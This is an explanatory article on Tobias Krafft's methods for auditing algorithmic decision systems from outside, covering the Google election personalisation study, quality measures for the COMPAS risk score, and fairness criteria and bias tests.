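# Tobias Krafft on how to audit algorithmic decision systems

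## Who is Tobias Krafft, and what does he mean by auditing an algorithm?

Tobias D. Krafft is a German computer scientist who studies how outsiders can examine software that rates or sorts people, such as systems that score credit, predict reoffending or rank search results. (P. M. Krafft, who also writes on algorithms and equity, is a different person.) He did his research in Kaiserslautern, where Katharina Zweig, a professor of theoretical computer science, leads the Algorithm Accountability Lab. Zweig also runs the university's degree programme in socioinformatics, the study of how IT systems and society affect each other. Krafft wrote most of his publications with co-authors, most often Zweig.

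Krafft's master's thesis won the 2017 Weizenbaum award, the student prize of FIfF, a German association of computer professionals for peace and social responsibility. The thesis examined COMPAS, a program that courts in some US states use to predict whether offenders will commit further crimes, and the gap between two measures of how good its predictions are. Krafft hoped that Germany would introduce such software, if at all, only after a thorough public debate. Hügel (2017), speaking for the jury in *Laudatio für den 1. Preis*, went further and said that fully automated decisions in criminal justice were hardly defensible.

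Krafft then became a doctoral student in Zweig's lab. The university accepted his thesis, *Black-Box Analysis of Algorithmic Decision-Making Systems*, on 9 October 2024, with Zweig as advisor. He wrote it for people who have a stake in these systems but no training in computer science: patient and consumer advocates, charities, regulators, social scientists, and biomedical researchers. The thesis presents a process model, a sequence of steps for investigating a system from outside, and ends with demands on lawmakers.

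He has also had ties to business. His slides for a legal-technology workshop in May 2019, *Was kann „Künstliche Intelligenz“ (KI)* (2019), give his affiliations as the Technical University of Kaiserslautern and a company called Trusted AI GmbH. A December 2023 leaflet from the consultancy CPC AG, *KI Projekt Check Up* (2023), still lists him as a contact with a trusted-ai.com address. No dated source for his present role turned up.

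### Rules that experts write and rules that a program learns

The software in question is called an algorithmic decision-making system, or ADM system. Krafft and Zweig (2018), in *Wie Gesellschaft algorithmischen Entscheidungen auf den Zahn fühlen kann* (roughly, "how society can probe algorithmic decisions"), define it as a program that takes a set of properties of a person or object and computes a single value from them. The value may be a score, or a class such as "invite" or "reject". This definition covers both a bank's credit check and Facebook's news feed, which has to rate posts before it can sort them.

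Take a program that scores job applicants. It receives each applicant's school grades, years of experience and references, and returns a number; the employer invites everyone above a cut-off. In the simplest case the program multiplies each property by a weight and adds up the results:

score = w₁ × grades + w₂ × years of experience + w₃ × references

In an expert system, people set the weights. A recruiter decides that a year of experience is worth two points, and a programmer types that in. If a rejected applicant complains, someone can ask the recruiter why. In a learned system, the developers supply records of past applicants and what became of them, and a machine-learning method looks for properties, and combinations of properties, that go along with the recorded results. It tries out weights, compares the scores with the records and adjusts the weights. Since no person chose them, nobody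 can give a reason why a year of experience is worth two points.

Krafft's workshop slides turn this into a handicraft exercise. Each participant gets a chart of red faces for criminals and green faces for innocent citizens, placed according to two invented measurements. The participant positions a wooden skewer to separate the colours as well as possible, then glues it down. The skewer is now a decision rule that classifies a new person, such as a Frau Müller with values of 5.5 and 4.0, as criminal or innocent depending on which side of it her point falls. Every possible position misclassifies someone, and Krafft holds that society should decide whether it is worse to suspect the innocent or to miss the guilty.

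The FIfF jury objected to the term "algorithm". Hügel argued that these systems are large composite pieces of software, not single well-defined algorithms, and asked why we don't just call them software. The objection has some force for an auditor. An applicant can be rejected because of the weights, but also because of the cut-off or a form that garbled the grades. An examination of "the algorithm" in the narrow sense would miss the last two.

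### When bias becomes discrimination

Krafft and his co-authors Marc Hauer and Katharina Zweig use "bias" neutrally, to mean a deviation from a statistical standard, whereas in everyday speech the word is an accusation. By their definition, the applicant score is biased on purpose, because the employer bought it to favour people with good references. A skewed result may even be accurate, if what it describes is itself skewed.

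Bias becomes discrimination when the deviation concerns a protected attribute, a characteristic on which the law forbids unequal treatment in the given context. Germany's General Equal Treatment Act covers race or ethnic origin, gender, religion or secular belief, disability, age and sexual identity. Whether unequal treatment is forbidden also depends on the context. In the three authors' example, a privately owned shop may admit only women, but an employer may not treat applicants differently because of their sex. Establishing discrimination therefore requires a legal judgement as well as statistical evidence of bias.

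Learned systems pick up discrimination from the records they are trained on. The 2019 slides cite a German field experiment by Kaas and Manger in which applications with German-sounding names received 14% more interview offers than those with Turkish-sounding names. A program trained on such employers' decisions will learn the same preference.

Krafft argues that withholding the protected attribute, the obvious remedy, does not work reliably. One reason is that other properties can stand in for it. Krafft, Hauer and Zweig mention a French system for allocating university places that took account of where applicants lived. An address is not a protected attribute, but only fairly wealthy people can afford to live near many renowned universities, so the address partly indicated wealth.

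The skewer exercise gives another reason. In a second round, Krafft splits the faces into men and women, and each group has a skewer position that separates criminals from innocent citizens without error. When both groups share one chart and one skewer, two female criminals are classed as innocent and two innocent citizens as criminals. The shared rule discriminates against men, although it doesn't use anyone's sex. The data were invented to make this point, so they don't show how often real data behave this way, but they do refute the claim that a program that ignores sex must treat men and women alike. Auditors also have a more practical reason to want people's sex on record, because without it they can't compare how men and women fare.

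### Tests, audits and the missing answer key

Krafft, Hauer and Zweig define testing and auditing separately, although the two words are often used interchangeably. In their definition of testing, taken from a 1990 glossary by the engineers' association IEEE, the tester runs a system under specified conditions, observes or records the results, and evaluates some aspect of the system. Their definition of an audit comes from ISO 19011, the international guideline on auditing, which describes a systematic, independent and documented process for gathering evidence and judging objectively how far stated criteria are met.

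To test the applicant score, a tester might submit a thousand applications, submit them again with only the sex changed, and count how many scores move by more than a point. The requirement was that no more than ten should. The test provides evidence for an audit, in which someone independent of the employer decides which criteria apply, chooses tests for them, records both and reaches a verdict. A test result is only as useful as the requirement behind it, and "make no discriminatory decisions" is too vague to test until someone turns it into a number, such as the limit of ten.

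The three authors also use "audit" in a second sense, taken from Christian Sandvig and colleagues, who in 2014 described algorithm audits as a sort of field experiment on a particular platform and classified them by how the inputs reach the system. A study that measures how much Google's results differ between users is an audit in Sandvig's sense. It meets the ISO 19011 definition only if someone has set a limit on how much the results may differ, because that standard requires a criterion to judge them against. Much of Krafft's own empirical work is exploratory in this way, so it helps to ask which kind of audit each study was.

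To test whether a system's outputs are right, the tester needs to know the correct answers. Software engineers call any source of correct answers an oracle. The most common is a ground truth, a set of cases whose correct outcomes are already known. An oracle is easy to find for a program that sorts books by title, but there is none for many decisions about people, which is known as the oracle problem.

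Suppose the score rejects an applicant who would have done the job well. She never starts, so there is no record of her work, and, as Krafft points out, she cannot refute the prediction even in principle. The same is true of someone a court keeps in prison because of a high risk score. The employer does learn how the people it hired turned out, but this gives only a partial ground truth, because it covers only those the score let through. Past hiring decisions are no better as a standard, because a score that repeats the old recruiters' prejudice would agree with them perfectly.

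Scores that express probabilities pose a further problem. If a program gives someone a 40% risk of reoffending, the figure describes a group in which forty of every hundred people with the same recorded properties reoffend. What this one person goes on to do neither confirms nor contradicts it. Krafft's slides call scoring individuals this way "algorithmic guilt by association". Even with a perfect record of outcomes, an auditor can check such scores only across many people.

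Search engines are even harder to check. Krafft and Zweig contrast them with predictions of reoffending, where one can at least wait and see who offends again. Nobody knows which results a search for a politician's name should return, or in what order, either for the public as a whole or for one user. Auditors can still ask questions that don't require knowing the right answer, such as whether two users get different lists, or whether men and women with the same qualifications get the same score. Some of the fairness measures that compare groups work this way.

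### Four kinds of black box

In this literature, a black-box system is one whose decision rules the examiner cannot see or cannot understand. Software engineers also speak of black-box testing when they could look inside but choose not to. Krafft, Hauer and Zweig distinguish four situations by what the examiner knows about the inputs and outputs, so the same program can be a different kind of black box to different people.

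An examiner may see only the outputs. Suppose a newspaper obtains the list of applicants the score ranked highest, and four in five are men. That looks suspicious, but the newspaper doesn't know who applied. If four in five applicants were men, and the men and women had similar qualifications, an even-handed score would produce a list like this. Outputs alone can raise a suspicion but hardly ever settle it, because an extreme output can always come from an extreme input that nobody outside has seen.

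In other cases the examiner can see and vary some inputs, while others stay unknown or fixed. The recruitment site might also record how applicants behaved on earlier visits. An examiner who submits paired applications from two accounts may then find that the woman's application scores lower, but be unable to tell whether her sex or her account's history made the difference. Repeating the experiment with many accounts can make account history a less likely explanation, but the finding remains a correlation because the examiner cannot rule out every hidden input. Most large online platforms fall into this category. In Krafft and Zweig's description, Google Search receives a user's query together with a hidden profile of the user, and the pool of possible results is also unknown.

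The tester can learn much more when all inputs and the resulting outputs are visible. They can change only the applicant's sex and, if the program has no random element, attribute any change in the score to it. Most of the methods the three authors collect are meant for this situation. A single pair of applications can prove that sex makes a difference, but testing can't prove that it never does, because nobody can try every possible applicant. Ten properties with ten possible values each already make ten billion different applicants.

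Finally, some systems are open to inspection but have rules too complex for anyone to understand, such as a neural network whose weights are all available. The examiner can run every test that works on a system with visible inputs and outputs, plus a few that require access to the inside, such as checking which parts of the network the test cases activate.

The four-way division is about explaining outputs and does not rank what an examiner can find out in general. To check how often a risk score is right, an examiner needs the scores and the later outcomes, but not most of the inputs. Krafft and Zweig could therefore assess COMPAS without access to its code, using a data set that the US newsroom ProPublica had published.

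### Why the source code reveals little

People debating such systems often demand that the code be published. This would be a real gain for an expert system, whose code contains the decision rules, such as the recruiter's two points per year of experience. The code of a learned system consists largely of instructions for learning. In Krafft's exercise, the equivalent is the instruction to lay the skewer where it best separates red from green. Every participant gets the same instruction, but the skewer's final position depends on the faces on the chart, so a reader who hasn't seen the chart cannot say what will happen to Frau Müller. Krafft, Hauer and Zweig therefore leave code review out of their list of usable audits for machine-learned systems, although Sandvig and colleagues had included it.

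An examiner could also ask for the learned weights, but how much they reveal depends on the model. With three weights, as in the formula above, anyone can see how much each factor counts, though even the developers still cannot justify the learned rule, because seeing a weight doesn't explain why it is right. With millions of weights, the system is again open but unintelligible.

Publishing how an algorithm works can also do harm. Krafft and Zweig recall that after Google's founders published PageRank, their method for ranking web pages, in 1998, site owners set up link farms, hid popular search terms on their pages and bought links from credible sites to rank higher than the designers had intended. They conclude that designers have to balance informing the public against keeping the system hard to manipulate. The argument is strongest for search engines and recommendation systems, and weaker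 for a risk score that relies on age and criminal record, which people can't change quickly.

*Inside the black box*, a paper by Arora and Calegari that the German political foundation Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung published in May 2026, reports that reviews of source code and model parameters are rare because few companies allow them. Arora and Calegari also consider Google's ranking systems and models such as GPT too large, too often updated and too dependent on data for anyone to inspect fully.

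Code is still useful to an auditor because it can show which properties go into the applicant score, where the cut-off lies, and what the developers counted as success when they trained the system, such as a supervisor's rating or merely an earlier recruiter's approval. Those are human decisions, and an examiner who has only inputs and outputs must guess at them.

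## What can an outsider find out about a closed system?

An examiner who cannot look inside a system can still study its inputs and outputs. Krafft calls the whole investigation a black-box analysis. In *Why Do We Need to Be Bots?* (2020), he, Hauer and Zweig divide it into five steps: choosing a form of access, collecting data, cleaning the data, analysing them and reporting the result.

Mistakes at one step of an audit carry over into the next. If auditors have the wrong form of access, they cannot answer their question from the data, however good their statistics are. During collection, software can fail or the wrong people can volunteer. Cleaning can remove the unusual cases the auditors were looking for. An analyst may measure what is easy to count and miss the harm that prompted the investigation. A report may claim too much, for instance by treating a few weeks of results as the system's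 permanent behaviour.

Avoiding these mistakes takes knowledge of the subject as well as of computing. A patient advocate knows what people with Parkinson's disease search for, but probably can't program a browser plug-in. Krafft's thesis, *Black-Box Analysis of Algorithmic Decision-Making Systems*, offers such specialists a process model they can adapt to their own field. He developed and tried it out in several studies from different disciplines. How much it can reveal depends on the access available, and the studies give regulators an idea of how much effort an outside investigation takes when a platform provides none. Krafft concedes that black-box analysis alone cannot overcome some of its limits.

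### Four ways to get at the data

Krafft, Hauer and Zweig take four forms of access from the 2014 classification by Sandvig and colleagues. An auditor might suspect that a recruitment website shows well-paid jobs to men more often than to women.

In a noninvasive user audit, the auditor only observes what real users do and see. New York University's Ad Observatory did this in September 2020, when it invited people to install a browser add-on that sent it the political advertisements they saw on Facebook. On the jobs site, this kind of audit would show how many well-paid posts men and women see, but not the reason for any difference, because the women may have typed in different searches.

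A crowdsourced audit removes that explanation by giving all volunteers the same queries, which they or a program in their browser enter. Volunteers bring real profiles built from years of clicks, which an auditor could hardly invent. But the auditor doesn't know what those profiles contain, so a difference between men's and women's results may have a cause other than gender. Harpenau, Abbasi and Wiewiorra (2025), in *A cross-domain framework for auditing algorithms*, add that people who let a browser extension track them may differ from other users. An auditor who draws participants at random can at least show statistically that certain profiles correlate with certain results.

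To isolate a cause, the auditor can create artificial users who differ only in sex and have bots operate their accounts. This method, called a sock puppet audit, gives the auditor a great deal of control as long as the bots pass for real users. Harpenau and colleagues point out that the imitation becomes less convincing after the first few interactions, that a site may require a phone number for each account, and that it may block accounts it identifies as fake.

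A scraping audit uses a program instead of users to query the site, either by controlling a browser or through an API, an interface that lets programs exchange data. Hauer and colleagues (2020) used scraping to compare the h-indices that different platforms gave for hundreds of renowned scientists. The h-index measures a researcher's output and citations. The auditor can send large numbers of queries and adjust each one based on the previous answer. Because scraping uses no user profiles, however, it cannot show how the jobs site treats women, and an API may return different results from those users see on the screen.

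### The Google election study

In *What did you see?*, Krafft, Gamer and Zweig (2018) used a crowdsourced audit to find out how much Google personalised its search results before the German federal election of 24 September 2017. They were responding to concern about the "filter bubble", a term that the internet activist Eli Pariser made popular in 2011. Pariser had shown that two friends who searched Google for "Egypt" got very different results, and he feared that people would end up with different facts.

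According to the team, filter bubbles endanger public debate when four conditions are all met: the selection is tailored to the individual, different groups see little of the same content, the content is politically one-sided, and users rarely look elsewhere. The team measured tailoring and overlap, examined content only in part, and did not investigate where else people got their news.

Six of Germany's state media authorities commissioned the project, and the news site Spiegel Online helped recruit volunteers, who installed a plug-in for Chrome or Firefox. Every four hours, if the browser was open, the plug-in searched Google and Google News for the names of seven parties and nine of their leading politicians. It sent the first page of results to the project's server, along with the user's approximate location, browser language and Google login status. The research institute HIIG noted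 at the time that the plug-in did not collect users' own searches, which anyone could check because the team had published the source code.

People installed the plug-in 4,384 times, but after cleaning, the data covered only 1,705 users of Google Search and 1,550 of Google News. The first Firefox version had given every user the same identification number, so the team discarded its data, which made up 34% of the donated links for Search and 41% for News. Some result lists repeated a single link throughout. Others ran to 200 results because users had changed their settings, and the team cut these to the standard ten.

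The team also kept only lists in which more than half the links led to German websites. This rule screened out foreign results, but it must also have removed some of the lists that differed most from the rest, and the study was meant to find out how much the lists differed.

The plug-in may have affected what it measured. Google's statistics showed a rise in searches for the Greens and for two of the politicians, Dietmar Bartsch and Katrin Göring-Eckardt, once the plug-in was running. Krafft and colleagues expected little effect on the results because the plug-in never clicked on a link, but they could not rule one out.

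Since nobody knows the correct list of results for "Angela Merkel", the team compared donors with each other. For each term and search time, it took every pair of donors and counted the links that both had received. From this it calculated what it called the room for personalisation:

room for personalisation = average list length − average number of shared links

The average list for Merkel had 9.0 links, of which two donors shared 7.9 and did not share 1.1. For all nine politicians, the number of unshared links was between one and two. Google News normally returned 20 results, and for the politicians any two donors shared 17 or 18 of them.

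Search results for parties varied more, with two to four links that a pair of users did not share. Much of this difference came from location, since a user in Berlin might get the website of a party's Berlin branch while a user in Munich got the Munich branch's website. The team therefore repeated the count without websites whose address clearly named a place.

| Party | Links not shared | Without local websites |
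|---|---|---|
| Greens | 3.1 | 1.0 |
| SPD | 2.8 | 1.6 |
| FDP | 3.2 | 1.7 |
| CDU | 3.6 | 1.8 |
| Die Linke | 3.3 | 1.9 |
| AfD | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| CSU | 3.7 | 3.4 |

The AfD's figure hardly moved because its results contained no websites of local branches. The CSU was an unusual case because it runs only in Bavaria, where the team had few data donors, partly because of the summer holidays. Its results therefore had few local links to remove. News reports seemed to account for much of the remaining difference, and the team recommended a closer look at their content.

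A stricter measure, the share of pairs who received exactly the same links, gives a very different impression. It was 45% for Göring-Eckardt and 27% for Merkel, but only 0.6% for the CDU. One local website is enough to make two lists count as different. The share can also be low even when several people see identical lists. If five people in a hundred see one list, six see another, and everyone else's list is unique, only 25 of the 4,950 possible pairs match, or about 0.5%.

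The room for personalisation counts every difference between two lists, whatever its cause, so it tends to overstate personalisation. One donor received three news stories above the results for Göring-Eckardt just after midnight and none four hours later, and the team couldn't explain from outside why such stories appeared and disappeared. The measure can also understate personalisation, because two donors with similar tastes might receive the same personalised link. An average can also hide a small group. If 2% of users were in a bubble and shared two links with everyone else instead of eight, the overall average would fall by only about a quarter of a link.

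Krafft and colleagues looked for such groups by removing every link that at least 70% of users had seen and grouping the lists by the remaining links. They found mostly regional clusters. The clearest division was by language. Donors whose news stories carried English time stamps ("1 hour ago") received much the same results whether they were in Kaiserslautern, Belgium or Denmark. A user near Paris who searched for "AfD" also got the French development agency, which has the same initials. The team produced similar lists by changing the search language in a Google account, and thought this setting was the most likely explanation.

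The project concluded that Google's algorithm had not created isolated filter bubbles. The 2019 paper on the project, also called *What did you see?*, describes the opportunity for a filter bubble in these data as "negligible". Krafft and Zweig wrote that the result took away the foundation of Pariser's theory for Google's search engine, though they limited the finding to the search terms and period studied.

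The donors had selected themselves, which further limits what the study can show. If most were Spiegel Online readers with similar interests, even a strongly personalised search engine might have given them similar lists. The team doubted that this explained the result, because English-language users from several countries, a varied group, also got similar lists. That argument is reasonable but rests on a handful of people. The study still makes strong personalisation of these 16 searches unlikely for most donors, a much stronger conclusion than Pariser's example of two friends could support.

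Uniform results aren't necessarily balanced. If Google had favoured one newspaper for everybody, the donors' lists would still have matched. The team compared how often news sites appeared in the results with how many visitors they had, but many of those visitors come through Google, so visitor numbers are not an independent standard.

### Stem cell advertisements and the trouble with bots

Reber and colleagues (2020), including Krafft, applied the crowdsourced approach to medicine. They checked which advertisements Google showed for keywords such as "Parkinson" to find out whether advertisers of unproven stem cell therapies actively target patients.

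This question is in one respect easier than the one about the election, because an advertisement for an unproven treatment is a problem wherever it appears, and finding it on one screen is enough to show that the problem exists. Targeting is harder to establish. An advertiser can buy the keyword "Parkinson", so that anyone who types it may see the advertisement, or Google may show the advertisement to people whose profiles suggest that they are ill. Investigators have to compare patients with healthy people who enter the same keywords to tell these apart.

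Search engines return a web page that a plug-in can read easily, but Krafft and colleagues saw only poor options for studying social networks in 2018. No interface gave researchers access to only the political posts in a user's feed. Volunteers would have had to open their entire accounts, including private messages, or send in screenshots that someone would have to describe by hand.

The remaining option is to use bots, which explains the title *Why Do We Need to Be Bots?* Krafft, Hauer and Zweig consider bots useful where a platform has no suitable API, or where typing and clicking are part of what the auditor wants to study. They also warn against underestimating how hard it is to build bots that the platform doesn't recognise. An auditor would notice if the platform blocked a bot's account. But if the platform recognised the bots and showed them different content from what people see,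 the auditor would collect data that looked complete but only described how the platform treats bots.

### Why a clean result never clears a system

Krafft, Hauer and Zweig say that all their test methods can prove bias but none can disprove it, because nobody can try every possible input. The operator could also change the software the day after the test.

Auditors can still put a limit on how common a problem is. If 3,000 randomly chosen cases show no difference, the auditors can be about 95% confident that fewer than one case in a thousand is affected. This works only if the cases represent the people the system deals with, and on a large platform one in a thousand is still a lot of people. The election study's main finding is also a negative result, so it depends heavily on who took part and which terms the plug-in searched for.

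Hidden inputs weaken positive findings too. When two real users get different results, the cause may be their location, their language setting or an experiment the company is running.

The three authors want auditors to document and justify their design choices carefully whenever someone may use the results to support or refute a legal or social claim. They give their own election study as an example. They could not use an API, so they had to choose between bots and volunteers. They chose volunteers, let them select themselves and devised several measures of personalisation. Other choices would have produced different numbers. Just leaving out local websites reduced the Greens' figure from three links to one.

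Krafft and Zweig consider black-box analysis insufficient for software that public authorities use, even when it works. Outsiders showed that the quality figure advertised for COMPAS, though correct, was misleading for the way courts use the program. They could do so only because ProPublica had published the necessary data, and by then the courts had been using the program for years. Krafft and Zweig argue that a system the state pays for and uses should meet a high standard from the start, and that the public should not have to discover that it doesn't. They call for a standardised process that assures quality during development and continues to evaluate the system in use.

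They also doubt that the public is ready to act as a watchdog. In a US study they cite, over 60% of the Facebook users questioned did not know that an algorithm selects what appears in their news feed. They point out that this figure is very uncertain because the study had only 40 participants.

### Asking the question before choosing the data

Harpenau and two fellow economists give more detailed instructions for auditing online platforms in a working paper from the German research institute WIK. The paper also builds on Sandvig's classification, but it cites none of Krafft's work. The economists derived their instructions from published audits of two problems: platforms failing to remove harmful content and favouring their own products.

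In their procedure, the auditor first chooses an algorithm and a specific risk, including who might suffer what harm. The auditor then decides whether the audit has to establish a cause or only describe what happens, and whether it needs the platform's help. Only after these decisions does the auditor choose a general approach, measures, and a way of collecting data. The remaining steps are to prepare for practical obstacles, analyse the data, check how robust the results are, and report them.

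Krafft's five steps start with access, which comes much later in the WIK framework. The order matters because investigators who begin with the data they can get may end up answering a more convenient question. Krafft and colleagues acknowledge that they examined a search engine rather than the "much more vulnerable" social media mainly because search results were easier to obtain. Under the WIK sequence, they would have had to state at the outset which risk they were leaving unexamined, though they would still have lacked access to Facebook. Harpenau and colleagues advise against an audit if its practical problems have no adequate solution.

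The separate robustness check is another useful addition. The auditor repeats the analysis with different assumptions and rules for filtering the data. In the election study, the researchers could have restored the lists with mostly foreign links and measured how far the overlap fell.

The WIK framework also includes methods that examine more than inputs and outputs, such as surveys, reviews of internal documents, and experiments on users. It describes one experiment in which researchers hid Amazon's own brands from some shoppers and observed what they bought instead. Such an experiment can show whether a ranking harms anyone, which comparing result lists cannot.

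Krafft's model also has advantages. It is not limited to online platforms, and he tried it out in investigations. The WIK authors assembled theirs from other people's studies and acknowledge that it may fit less well outside the two areas they examined. An advocacy group with a suspicion and little money will probably find Krafft's five steps easier to follow, but it would do well to write down the risk it is worried about before starting.

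## How should an auditor choose and document quality and fairness measures?

After writing down the risk, an auditor must quantify it. For a system that rates people, this usually requires a quality measure, which compares the outputs with the correct answers, and a fairness measure, which compares how the system treats different groups. There are many of each, and the same system can score well on one and poorly on another.

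Krafft's master's thesis, *Qualitätsmaße binärer Klassifikatoren im Bereich kriminalprognostischer Instrumente der vierten Generation* (2018), asks why evaluators of crime-prediction software nearly always use the same quality measure, and whether that measure suits a courtroom. Its test case is COMPAS, made by the US company Northpointe. The program turns the answers to 137 questions into a raw score, using a formula the company keeps secret. It then puts the person in one of ten bands by comparing the score with those of a reference group of 7,381 offenders. Bands eight to ten mean high risk.

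### Two ways to grade the same ranking

The usual measure is the area under the ROC curve, or AUC. To draw the curve, an evaluator tries every possible cut-off and plots the share of reoffenders who score above it against the share of non-reoffenders who do. The area has a simpler meaning too. If someone picks one reoffender and one non-reoffender at random, the AUC is the probability that the reoffender has the higher score:

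AUC = correctly ordered pairs ÷ all pairs of a reoffender and a non-reoffender

A random ordering gets about 0.5 and a perfect one gets 1. The rival measure, PPVₖ, depends only on who is at the top of the list:

PPVₖ = reoffenders among the k highest scores ÷ k

Krafft sets k to the number of people who actually reoffended, so a perfect ranking again scores 1. PPVₖ is then also the share of all reoffenders who are in the top group.

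Suppose that 10 out of 100 people reoffend. Two of them are ranked 1 and 2, and the other eight are ranked 11 to 18. There are 10 × 90 = 900 pairs of one reoffender and one non-reoffender. The first two reoffenders rank above all 90 non-reoffenders, which makes 180 correct pairs, and the other eight each rank above 82, which makes 656. The AUC is 836/900, or about 0.93. Yet only two of the top ten reoffend, so PPVₖ is 20%.

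No ranking with two reoffenders in the top ten can have a higher AUC than this one. To prove it, Krafft splits the list after position k. Reordering people within either part leaves PPVₖ unchanged but alters the AUC, which is highest when the reoffenders come first in each part and lowest when they come last. If k₁ people reoffend, k₂ do not (and k₁ is no larger than k₂), and PPVₖ equals a, then:

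highest AUC = 1 − (1 − a)² × k₁/k₂

lowest AUC = a × (1 − (1 − a) × k₁/k₂)

In the example, a PPVₖ of 20% is compatible with any AUC from 0.18 to 0.93. The thesis gives 0.75 as the largest possible gap between the two measures. The formula gives this value when a fifth of the people reoffend and none of them reaches the top group. For rarer crimes, the gap can be larger. If the ten reoffenders held ranks 11 to 20, PPVₖ would be zero and the AUC would be 0.89.

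### What the COMPAS figures mean for a judge

The AUC became popular through research on detecting signals in noise. In a typical experiment, a listener knows that one of two time intervals contains a signal and has to say which. A judge rarely faces two offenders knowing that exactly one will reoffend. Krafft thinks judges are more likely to place offenders on an inner scale and refuse probation above a certain point, a process that PPVₖ models better. The AUC also ignores how far apart the scores are. A program that gave every future reoffender a risk of 10% and everyone else 9% would have a perfect AUC. Krafft concedes that PPVₖ has the same flaw.

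Krafft was also puzzled by the low standards for criminal justice tools. Their evaluators accept an AUC of 0.65 to 0.75, while a review in reproductive medicine calls an AUC below 0.7 poor and one above 0.8 good. Northpointe advertised studies in which COMPAS scored between 0.68 and 0.71.

With the data that ProPublica had published for Broward County, Florida, he calculated both measures for two COMPAS scales.

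| | Any reoffending | Violent reoffending |
|---|---|---|
| People | 11,777 | 12,526 |
| Reoffended within two years | 36% | 9% |
| AUC | 0.69 | 0.68 |
| PPVₖ | 53% | 20% |
| Reoffended among those in bands 8 to 10 | 58% | 18% |

On the general scale, 2,260 of the 4,262 top-ranked people reoffended. A judge who detained all 4,262 would have locked up 2,002 people with no recorded new offence and released another 2,002 who did reoffend. On the violence scale, the two measures differ by 0.48, which the thesis calls alarming.

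That comparison is somewhat unfair to COMPAS. A random ordering has an AUC of 0.5 however rare the crime is, but its PPVₖ equals the share of people who reoffend. For violent crime, random scores would therefore produce a gap of about 0.41 between the two measures. Relative to chance, the violence scale is the better of the two scales, because people in its top group reoffended 2.3 times as often as the average person, compared with 1.5 times on the general scale. The AUC is also useful for comparing tools from different places, because it doesn't depend on a cut-off or on how common reoffending is.

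The practical criticism is stronger. Nobody could tell from an AUC of 0.68 that more than four in five people whom COMPAS put in its high-risk bands for violence had no recorded violent offence in the next two years. That proportion also doesn't depend on Krafft's idealised judge, who knows the district's reoffending rate and can rank everyone in it. An auditor should report such a figure alongside the AUC, for the cut-off courts actually use.

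The results come from one program in one county. Krafft notes that the data don't make clear how the sheriff's office defined reoffending, or whether everyone was free for the full two years. He doesn't recommend relying on PPVₖ alone either, since doctors had warned against this in breast cancer screening. He concludes that a society introducing such a tool should treat the choice of measure as one of its most important modelling decisions.

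### Two kinds of fairness that rarely go together

COMPAS also set off a dispute about fairness. ProPublica found that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to be in the high-risk group. Northpointe replied that it used a different fairness criterion.

Krafft, Hauer and Zweig give two common criteria. Let Y be the correct answer and Ŷ the system's output, with 1 for the desired class, such as "qualified" or "accept". Let A be the protected attribute, with the values α and β. Separation requires equal acceptance rates among the qualified and also among the unqualified:

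P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, A = α) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, A = β)

P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0, A = α) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0, A = β)

Independence requires only that the system accept the same share of each group:

P(Ŷ = 1 | A = α) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = β)

For example, one group of 100 applicants might have 50 qualified people and another group of 100 might have 20. In both groups, the system accepts 80% of the qualified and 10% of the unqualified.

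| | Group α | Group β |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified applicants accepted | 40 of 50 | 16 of 20 |
| Unqualified applicants accepted | 5 of 50 | 8 of 80 |
| All applicants accepted | 45% | 24% |
| Qualified among those accepted | 89% | 67% |

Separation holds exactly, but the employer accepts 45% of group α and 24% of group β. To achieve independence by raising group β's rate to 45%, the employer would have to accept at least 25 unqualified people from that group. That is 31% of the unqualified people in group β, compared with 10% in group α, so separation would fail.

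The last row causes trouble as well. An employer might reasonably want acceptance to mean the same thing in both groups, so that equal shares of those accepted are qualified. Let p be the share of a group that is qualified, and v the share of its accepted applicants who are. The definitions then imply:

acceptance rate of the unqualified = acceptance rate of the qualified × p/(1 − p) × (1 − v)/v

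If v is the same in both groups and p differs, the two acceptance rates cannot both match unless the system accepts no unqualified applicants. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2016) uses this kind of reasoning to explain the unequal error rates that ProPublica found in COMPAS. It argues that they arise when a tool without predictive bias is used on groups that reoffend at different rates. In *Fairness und Qualität algorithmischer Entscheidungen*, Zweig and Krafft also discuss two fairness measures that each make sense but cannot both hold.

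Someone therefore has to decide which inequality is worse. In *Qualitätsmaße algorithmischer Entscheidungssysteme in der Kriminalprognostik*, a short account of his thesis, Krafft wants developers to reach a consensus with society on fairness criteria while they design the system. Consensus may be hard to reach, given how ProPublica and Northpointe disagreed about COMPAS. But even without it, making the decision openly before the system goes into use is better than letting a developer make it without telling anyone.

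The choice also depends on the available data. Separation needs an oracle, in this case a trustworthy record of who was qualified. Independence needs no such record, but an auditor who relies on it ignores real differences in qualification.

### Choosing a test and setting the limit

In 2024 Krafft, Hauer and Zweig published a taxonomy to help auditors choose among the many tests for bias. For each test they state whether it needs an oracle, how much effort it takes, how far it can be automated, whether someone has to set a pass threshold, and whether an operator can run it on the auditor's behalf.

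| Test | Oracle | Effort | Automation | Limit needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separation | Yes | Medium | Full | Yes |
| Independence | No | Medium | Full | Yes |
| Counterfactual fairness | Yes | High | Full | Yes |
| Metamorphic testing | No | Medium | Full | Yes |
| Comparison with a similar system | No | Low or high | Medium or full | Sometimes |
| Adversarial testing | No | High | Full | Yes |

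The ratings are rough, and the three authors say they are not meant for comparing tests directly. "Full" automation begins only after people have done the preparation, which is often the hard part.

Resubmitting an application with only the sex changed is the simplest counterfactual test. But real people differ in more than one respect at a time. In the authors' example, the data contain sex and shoe size, so a copy that changes only the sex describes an unlikely person. A more elaborate version therefore starts with a causal graph, a diagram of which properties influence which others. The tester estimates the strength of each influence from data and adjusts the dependent properties along with the sex. This takes a lot of effort because it requires expert knowledge and some subjective judgement. The authors list the test among those that need an oracle, which is debatable, since comparing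 two outputs doesn't require knowing which one is right.

In metamorphic testing, the tester writes down how a change in the input should affect the output. For instance, if two applicants differ only in sex and years of experience, the more experienced one should score at least as high. An expert has to formulate these rules, but the tester doesn't need to know the correct scores and can generate applicants freely. The rules can also compare applicants who aren't matched. An auditor worried about age discrimination could require that a younger applicant with more experience generally score higher, whatever else differs.

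An auditor with no reliable record of who was qualified would drop separation and could start with metamorphic rules. Adversarial testing, which searches for small input changes that flip the result, would be a poor choice if the operator has to run the test cases. Each query depends on the answer to the previous one, and the search may take hundreds or thousands of queries.

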